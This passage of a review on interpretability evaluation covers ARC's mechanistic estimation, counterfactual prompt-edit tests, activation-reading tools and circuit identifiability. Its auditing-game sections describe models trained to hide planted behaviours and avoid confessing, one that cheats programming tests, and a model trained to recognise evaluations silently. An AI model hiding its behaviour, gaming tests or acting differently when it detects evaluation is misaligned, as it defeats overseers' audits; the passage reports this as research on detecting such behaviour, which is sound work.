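Here E_c and E_x are averages over random questions and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. If ε is 0.1, sampling uses 100 runs. For a model that rejects every résumé half the time, the variance is 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.0025, and the typical error is 5 percentage points. The estimator has to be at least as accurate as sampling in about the same time.

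ARC added the question c because an earlier version had only one average to estimate, so the explanation could contain the answer and the estimator could copy it. Now the explanation is fixed before c is drawn at random. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, so a table of answers would be far too long. ARC requires accuracy only on average over questions, because a question could contain a complicated program that the explanation doesn't cover.

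### What deduction from structure means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", which is a serious gap because its principle depends on the term. Its examples make the idea clearer. Suppose an estimator has an explanation that predicts an average output of 0 but contains no other information about the network. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation contains nothing about the network's structure that connects those 100 inputs with the others.

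ARC accepts this answer, though it looks absurd and will be badly wrong if the network always outputs 1, because ARC is worried about models that behave well on every input anyone has tried and badly on some others. The rule requires the explanation to include a reason why untested inputs should give similar results. ARC believes that if the network does always output 1, a short explanation of this exists. The estimator may output 1 once it is given that explanation.

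In the formula "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so a naive estimate for the whole is 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets. An explanation should point out this kind of overlap.

Other facts have no deeper reason. Suppose a network has 100 input bits but only the first ten matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation should state that only ten bits matter, and the estimator can then find the 49% by trying all the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling, so ARC's general requirement is only that its estimators match sampling. ARC expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

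### Results so far

In 2025, ARC found mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems. One of these problems is equivalent to finding the probability that a one-layer network with random weights outputs only zeros. ARC also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

The main result of 2026 is an algorithm for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron (a plain network without attention) before training, when its weights are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes the algorithm, which starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate means, variances and correlations for the units of the first layer. The algorithm then uses these to do the same for the second layer, and so on to the output,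 without running the network on any input.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 330,000 weights. In some cases the algorithm matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. Using as much arithmetic as N sampling runs, it sometimes estimated a probability of 1/(100N) to within 30%, although an event that rare would probably not occur in any of the N runs. But the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the program for the hardware.

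Trained networks have been much harder:

| Network | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, second-largest of two numbers | 10 | Fully understood; far cheaper than sampling |
| Trained, second-largest of three | 32 | More or less understood; roughly matches sampling |
| Trained, second-largest of ten | 432 | Not understood; doesn't match sampling |
| Random, four hidden layers | about 330,000 | Beats sampling |

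A random network a thousand times larger than a trained one is easier to predict because its weights have no structure, so the default assumptions are nearly right. Training creates particular correlations that the algorithm for random networks doesn't account for. ARC hopes that an explanation could be used to specify which correlations the algorithm should track.

In the network with 432 weights, ARC worked out what five of the 16 units do. One of them tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. ARC used these findings to build a larger network by hand that was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. Many researchers would call this a partial mechanistic explanation. ARC calls it incomplete because it doesn't yet give a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The other 11 units have denser connections, and the small errors in each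 approximation add up.

The closest results for language models come from ARC's earlier work on transformers with one to four layers. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, methods that used the networks' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did, but worse than the best methods that didn't use internals. Deduction has not yet matched sampling on any model that people use.

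### Explanations that people can't read

An explanation that meets ARC's standard may be as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible. ARC accepts this because an algorithm will read the explanation, and a person will need only the estimate. ARC also says in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have to hope that networks don't rely on concepts too alien for humans, but ARC's approach would work even if networks did.

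Ayonrinde and Jaburi's comparison with a zip file still applies in part. A zip file of the weights would be short enough to count as an explanation, but the principle excludes it because it wouldn't help an estimator answer questions quickly. But the principle doesn't require anyone to understand the result. A safety auditor who needs to know whether a model will do something catastrophic once in a billion uses could accept a number from a reliable algorithm. A rejected job candidate who wants to know what counted against them would learn nothing from such a number, unless someone used the estimator to compare rejection rates for different résumés.

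The estimator also doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. ARC replies that a solution would guarantee accuracy on average over training runs, so checking each explanation would be unnecessary. That is reasonable if the guarantee exists, but so far ARC has no such guarantee for a realistic model. Without one, users would have to check the estimates for common events against samples and hope that the method is equally accurate for rare ones.

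### Whether anyone can find the explanations

ARC is betting that every surprising behaviour of a computation has an explanation and, separately, that finding it is feasible. The first bet is a version of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the no-coincidence principle. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and the output of a random circuit ends in n zeros with a probability of about 1/2ⁿ, so we would expect about 2ⁿ inputs to have both properties. If n is 10, that is 1,024 inputs, and a circuit with none would be a remarkable coincidence. The conjecture is that some fast checking program can confirm a short explanation for every circuit with no such inputs, while accepting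 no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

Even if an explanation exists, it may be impossible to find by studying the finished network. A researcher at ARC notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be hopeless. ARC proposes recording each piece of structure as it forms during training. In this version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation alongside the network, in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took as long as the training itself, the cost of producing a model would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. But only developers can use this approach, because an outsider who downloads a finished model has no record of its training.

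ARC also considered whether an explanation could be too complicated to find in that time. Its example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some regularities on the grid depend on gliders, small patterns that travel across it, and describing a glider can take more bits than describing the rules. But gliders affect the grid only if they appear often enough by chance, so a search that examines as many random cells as the simulation does should also find them. This makes it plausible that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, though ARC presents the example only as one favourable case.

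Real data adds another difficulty. The researcher at ARC points out that studying a chatbot's weights can't show how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. ARC plans to learn such facts from samples and use deduction only for the model. It reasons that training may have shaped the model to look good to us, but that the questions people ask weren't selected to fool us. ARC has spent little time on the details of this plan. The same researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

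In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director thinks the first bet is very likely to succeed and the second has a less than even chance. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. If the approach fails, the director thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

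## Testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour on changed prompts

Someone who understands why a model rejected one candidate should be able to predict what it would do with a slightly different résumé. ARC hopes to deduce such predictions from a network's structure, but anyone who can run a model can apply a simpler test. They can use the explanation to predict the effect of a change to the prompt, then make the change and check the prediction.

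### Predicting the answers to related questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) introduced this test for explanations that language models write in their own words, and called the property it measures counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is correct.

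An explanation can also be true of the world and still fail to predict the model's answer to a related question. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. This explanation implies that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, but when asked whether it is, GPT-4 answered "no".

Chen and colleagues score an explanation on precision and generality, using only the changed questions for which it implies an answer. Precision is the share of those questions on which the model gives the implied answer. If the explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the precision is 83%. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions, so an explanation that covers varied questions scores higher than one that covers near-copies of the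 original.

GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01), although the raters agreed moderately with one another (0.39). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them more accurate about the model.

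An observer might have guessed many of the answers without the explanation, so precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation helped. Mayne and colleagues, and Hong and Roth, therefore measured uplift, which is how much better the guesses were with the explanation than without it.

Longer outputs need another adjustment, because readers can't predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into points, such as "the summary should include the key event", and checked how many held for the model's output on a new input. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share that held was 0.8 to 0.9 for news summaries and 0.5 to 0.6 for medical suggestions. The news result is less impressive than it looks because almost any summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have predicted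 much of this without an explanation. The study had no baseline for predictions made without explanations.

### The test as a procedure

It is easier to predict how often a definite behaviour occurs than to predict a whole text. For the hiring model, the test has four steps:

1. State the claim as an edit with a predicted effect, such as "changing the candidate's last job from director to assistant lowers the rejection rate by at least 30 percentage points".
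2. Make that edit and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
3. Run the original and edited prompts many times each, and ask the same yes-or-no question about every output: "Does it reject the candidate?"
4. Compare the change in the rate with the prediction.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran thousands of these tests for *Would this change your answer?*. One concerned a 50-line animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded product is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with published weights, gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. With the parameters renamed a and b, it misstated the range in 1 of 30.

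This suggests that the names led Gemma to treat max as the upper limit of the result. Other edits tested that idea and some alternatives:

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| max and min become a and b | 3% |
| Only max becomes a | 17% |
| Only min becomes offset | 7% |
| max and min become range and offset | 20% |
| max and min become upper and lower | 57% |
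| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| The user asks for bugs | 43% |

Changing either name removed most of the errors, so the mistake depends mainly on having both. Changing the rest of the script made little difference. Gemma still made the mistake more than half the time when the names were "upper" and "lower", so the problem extends to other names that suggest limits.

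The table also shows why the wording of a claim matters. "Gemma made the mistake because of the names max and min" could mean that any other names would have prevented it, or only that some other names would have. Only the weaker claim is true here, because a and b prevented the error but upper and lower often didn't. A single successful edit therefore supports only a claim about that edit. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish these two kinds of claim for classifiers as necessary and sufficient reasons, and prove that no method can find a necessary reason for every decision. In their example, a classifier chooses the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading, and for every part of that input, some replacement leaves the choice unchanged.

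An AI agent ran these experiments and wrote the explanation. It also rejected the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug to seem helpful, because the error persisted in 43% of answers when the user asked for bugs. But that rate is 44 points lower than the original, so the agent dismissed the idea too quickly. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong and treat only the measured rates as ground truth.

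### From conversations to tested claims

The system that found the randomNum error first samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question that stays fixed. Next, an agent runs 10 to 15 experiments with edited prompts, and a separate model answers the question for every response. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the system keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models.

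Karvonen and colleagues turned each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They dropped claims with changes in between, which reduces the risk that chance differences between samples produce a wrong label. The false claims are plausible because each concerns a possible cause that the agent had chosen to check.

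Three filters removed unsuitable claims:

- A judge scored how concrete the proposed mechanism was. This excluded cases such as a story's hero changing from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt.
- Another agent made each edit again from a written description, and the claim stayed only if the result was the same.
- A judge removed edits that changed more than one thing.

For Gemma, these filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The main results below also held on the unfiltered set.

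### Three tools that gave no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in sentences, and sparse autoencoders list the active features. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could use one of the tools up to five times.

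The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. The results for Gemma were:

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
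| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools made Gemini's predictions better than reading the conversation alone did, and two made them considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Making more tool calls made no difference, nor did having another AI model spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. Among 479 true claims for Gemma, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

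An explanation that omits a link between the prompt and the behaviour can mislead a predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that setting eliminated the behaviour. But the descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had generated the name on its own and that the default didn't matter. Without the descriptions, it had correctly judged that the default mattered.

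The autoencoder mostly shifted the predictor's answers towards "the edit has no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims, so the overall score barely changed.

People who use these tools often defend them as a source of ideas to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented cases where natural-language autoencoders served this purpose, including one in which Claude answered English prompts in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour in each of four such cases and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result weakens the case for the autoencoder as a source of ideas, because asking a model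 for guesses takes little effort. Finding out which guess is right is harder, and the tools didn't help with that here.

The test covered only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching because a predictor that could patch activations would be running something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also didn't test attribution graphs, which are designed to show how one feature affects another and might show the missing link between cause and behaviour.

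### Training a model to predict itself

The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes-or-no questions about their own past conversations, such as "If the parameters were renamed, would your answer change?" Both models became much better at predicting the results of new experiments, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 when given the same conversations.

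The training also helped in a setting it hadn't covered. The models judged personal disputes in which the user had stated an opinion, then said whether removing it would change their verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time. Afterwards it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model improved less, and still recognised only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

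Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations described specific edits confidently and were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations helped predictors, but mostly for decisions based on a short list of facts about a person. Unexpected behaviour in a long conversation is probably harder to explain.

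A model that predicts itself well may have access to its own internal states, or it may have learned how it behaves from the training examples, as another model could. To tell these apart, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on an equal number about Llama. A model with privileged access to its own states should predict itself better than the other model can, but neither model did.

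This is evidence against a large advantage in these two small models, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found an advantage with the same two models on planted hints, and Mayne and colleagues found a small one for larger models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn its general habits before any inside knowledge can improve its predictions, and that this would take more training data when the behaviours are varied.

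### Finding behaviours that researchers have planted

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. Because the researchers know the behaviour, they can measure how much a tool helps.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests, and was further trained to make it less likely to reveal that behaviour. An AI agent could chat with the model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about what the behaviour was.

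One group of models argued against laws regulating AI. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. This was one of the tools' best cases. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

- For models trained on documents describing the behaviour, tools that used the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
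- For models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%.
- For both kinds of model, when stronger training against confessing replaced the usual kind, these tools lowered the success rate by almost four points.

The best tool had another model write varied openings of texts for the target model to complete, without using the target's internals. This raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. The agent failed to use some good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating.

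Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because they add something to the activations that isn't in the prompt. If researchers train a model to hide a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for an active concept that nobody has mentioned. The cause of the randomNum error, however, was in the prompt, so an investigator who learned that Gemma represented the names max and min would still have to work out that they caused the mistake.

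*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after training on a narrow subject, using the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the average difference in activations translated into words like "culinary". An agent with this information identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model. A tool that detects these traces of narrow training may be useless on a model whose behaviour developed during ordinary training.

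### How the test model's training changes the result

In most auditing games, researchers train the test models in only one or two ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant the same three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Auditing tools still varied greatly in how well they detected the habits, and no training method consistently made them easiest or hardest to detect.

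The researchers also trained new models to imitate the first ones. Activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of cases for the first models but only 16.3% for the imitators. The imitators had learned from ordinary-looking answers, so they may have lacked the traces that the artificial training texts left in the first models. The most successful tools generally compared the altered model with a copy from before it was altered, which an investigator of a newly released model may not have. The models had only about a billion weights, so larger ones may give different results.

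Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces in experiments by Minder and colleagues, but was less reliable in those by Szablewski and colleagues. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the habit harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in four. Adding unrelated text is therefore not enough to make a test realistic.

Training can also make a test too hard by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models with the same planted beliefs about baking. Both expressed the beliefs 71% of the time, but one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A simple tool that translates activations into likely next words revealed the planted beliefs more often in the undamaged model. Across 19 models from the same collection, the tool's success correlated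 at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. A tool may therefore fail because the researchers broke the model, and they can't detect the damage by checking that the model shows the planted behaviour at a high rate.

For these reasons, the gains in auditing games don't conflict with the lack of uplift on natural behaviours. The tasks also differ, because the investigator in an auditing game has to discover an unknown behaviour, while the predictor in the study by Karvonen and colleagues has to decide whether a proposed cause is right.

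### Edits that change more than intended

The result of editing a prompt supports an explanation only if the edit isolates the factor the explanation cites. For example, replacing a candidate's name may also change their apparent sex, age and nationality, so a lower rejection rate wouldn't show which of these mattered.

One investigation of Gemma changed a prompt in a way that fits more than one explanation. Asked to write an introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma invented a story about the actor's secret donations to charity. It no longer did so when "Fans" replaced "Crew". The proposed explanation is that a definite group of recipients suggests charity and a vague group doesn't. But a crew also works with the actor and is much smaller than a fan base, and either difference could explain the result.

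A filter for edits that change several words won't catch this, because the edit changed only one word. The investigator would need to try other definite recipients, such as a neighbour or a school, and other vague ones. The randomNum case is more convincing because the agent tried several pairs of names, and the error rate rose with how strongly the names suggested limits.

### Prediction without understanding

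Accurate predictions don't require a good explanation. A perfect copy of the model being studied would predict every result without explaining any of them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 with no explanation, presumably because of its extensive knowledge of how language models behave.

Measuring uplift partly answers this objection, because an explanation gets no credit for what the observer already knew. But an explanation can still raise the score without identifying the real cause. If a model writes that it rejected someone for being overqualified, the statement may help an observer predict other rejections simply because overqualification and rejection tend to go together. Varied edits make this less likely, particularly if they separate the stated cause from whatever usually accompanies it.

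Given a prompt from a real conversation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. Moving the show from the top of the list to the end reduced this to 4 of 30. The show's fame hadn't changed, so it can't explain the difference.

The test checks claims about which features of a prompt affect the behaviour, so even a correct prediction about the list doesn't show how the network uses the order. Finding the algorithm also requires intervening on the activations.

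### Standing in for cases that nobody can check

Anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and measure the result, so they don't need a tool to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but reply that the test is a proxy for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Developers already use interpretability tools on such questions, with no known answers to check the results against.

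This is a good reply when a tool fails, because a tool that can't help explain a coding error with a visible cause deserves less trust when the cause is hidden. Success would be weaker evidence, since a tool might handle parameter names well and still miss that a model has recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison depends on how much the two kinds of question have in common.

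In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create a model known to recognise tests without saying so. They report that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests much more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%). Counting only unprompted remarks would therefore have wrongly suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often.

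Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it further to avoid discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol served as a label for each answer. Probes, activation oracles and a tool that translates activations into words did not reliably predict whether the symbol would appear.

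The label is imperfect. When a prompt identified Qwen as one of the invented models, it used the symbol on 99.7% of multiple-choice questions from a standard knowledge test, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in a safety test. It seems to have learned to recognise exam questions more than safety tests. Exam questions should be the easier case for the tools, so the tools' failure is still a bad sign. But the researchers built the tools for the model as it was before this training, which may have made them less accurate. The model was also specially trained, and Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that another training method could have made the same recognition easier or harder to detect.

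## Checking whether a rival explanation passes the same tests

Suppose a company finds a circuit in its hiring model that reproduces the model's rejections and runs through the candidate's last job title. An analyst then finds another circuit that passes the same tests but runs through the candidate's name. The company can't tell from the tests which circuit to fix. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, took the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters.

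Two explanations can differ without being rivals, as an account of what a cash register computes and an account of its wiring do. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If each network has only one mechanistic explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim, good tests should rule out at least one explanation in every incompatible pair.

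### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

The XOR function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A small network could compute it with two internal units. Unit 1 adds the inputs. Unit 2 adds them and subtracts 0.5, but never goes below zero. The output is 3 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2:

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
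| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To read the units as logic gates, an analyst has to choose a cut-off for each unit, above which it counts as on. Unit 1 computes "or" and unit 2 computes "and" if the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the reverse if they are 1.5 and 0.25. In both readings the output is on when the "or" unit is on and the "and" unit is off, so both fit every ordinary run.

An interchange test can separate these two readings. The analyst takes unit 1's value of 2 from the run on inputs 1 and 1 and puts it into the run on inputs 0 and 1. If unit 1 computes "and", both units are now on and the output should be off. If unit 1 computes "or", it was already on and the output should stay on. The network outputs 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, which is well above the cut-off for "on", so unit 1 computes "or".

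Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two internal layers of three units each to compute XOR, and found that many rival explanations of it passed tests by intervention. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's activations fitted an average of 535.8 interpretations as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for units that could carry out the steps. They found 159 mappings onto the network with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Since 56 different formulas of similar depth compute XOR, a search over all of them might have found many more.

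As the internal layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers of readings and mappings, up to about four functions, perhaps because it left fewer units for each function. Language models perform many tasks but are also much larger, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

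Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit.

### When the mapping does the work

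The number of rivals also depends on how freely an analyst may match the algorithm to the network. The simplest interchange tests swap the activations of whole units, and later versions swap activations along chosen directions. An analyst could go further and pass a layer's activations through any reversible function, swap some of the resulting numbers, and convert them back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this function is unrestricted, practically any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it.

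The proof's main conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and can lead to every possible output. Language models seem to meet both, at least approximately. The function can then recover the whole input from the activations and calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated. After a swap, it can set the activations to values that produce the required output. So the function carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to store the input.

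Sutter and colleagues tested this on a common task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Their algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough function, it reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models (small research models with published weights) that still had their random starting weights and couldn't do the task at all. The researchers measured accuracy on examples they hadn't used to fit the function, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. With linear functions, which can only recombine directions, accuracy came close to 100% only after the model had finished training.

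Allowing only linear functions therefore keeps the test informative, but it also assumes that networks store information as directions, and a high score can't confirm that assumption. An analyst who uses a more flexible function should run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the copy equally well, the fit isn't evidence of anything the network has learned.

### Searching for rivals in a language model

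Researchers can search deliberately for rival circuits, although they cannot list every circuit in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* for the names task in GPT-2 small, which has about 32,500 connections between its components. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With everything else set to zero, each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

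Chen and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms for the task are active during ordinary use. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the circuits differ. Each circuit works when the rest of the network is silenced, which never happens in ordinary use. When they removed one of the two circuits and kept everything else, including all of the other circuit's connections except the 96 that the two share, accuracy fell to about 46%, which is no better than guessing. If the other circuit were a separate working mechanism, it should have kept accuracy above chance, unless it depended on the shared connections or the rest of the network interfered with it.

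The 11 shared connections were also over 90% accurate on their own. When Chen and colleagues excluded three of them from the search, it could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, although it still found one for each of the two sentence patterns separately. These results fit a small common core with many interchangeable additions at least as well as they fit a collection of independent mechanisms.

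A circuit for an unrelated task can also be a rival explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Those circuits were made of large components, while circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks. But typically only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples.

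The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. The choice of method therefore affected the result more than the choice of task did. A circuit found with only one method can seem to describe the task when much of it reflects the method.

### Two analysts with the same tool

An analyst looking for a circuit has to choose how to silence the other components, how to score success, and how large the circuit may be, among other things. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter for someone who wants to file a circuit as official evidence of how a system works. The study again used GPT-2 small and the names task, and varied seven choices, with every option taken from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the success threshold.

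A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers the behaviour mainly depends on and how widely it is spread. Two settings chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to a few components in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections.

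Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which varied from 10 to 10,000 connections and was part of the statement. The controls show how much:

| Comparison | Discovered circuits that disagree | Random circuits that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same way of scoring success | 59.4% | – |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same circuit size, statement names only the layers | 27.1% | 38.2% |

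Standardising any of the other choices removed at most about three points. Discovered circuits agree more often than random circuits of the same size, so they carry some information about the model. They look less consistent than random ones in the first row because random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component, and so all produce the same statement.

For the question of where the behaviour is located, 27% is a fairer figure than 73%, but it averages over very different cases. The circuits with 5,000 or more connections never disagreed, while among smaller circuits of equal size, the full statements disagreed between 34% and 58% of the time. People hope to find small circuits because they are easier to understand.

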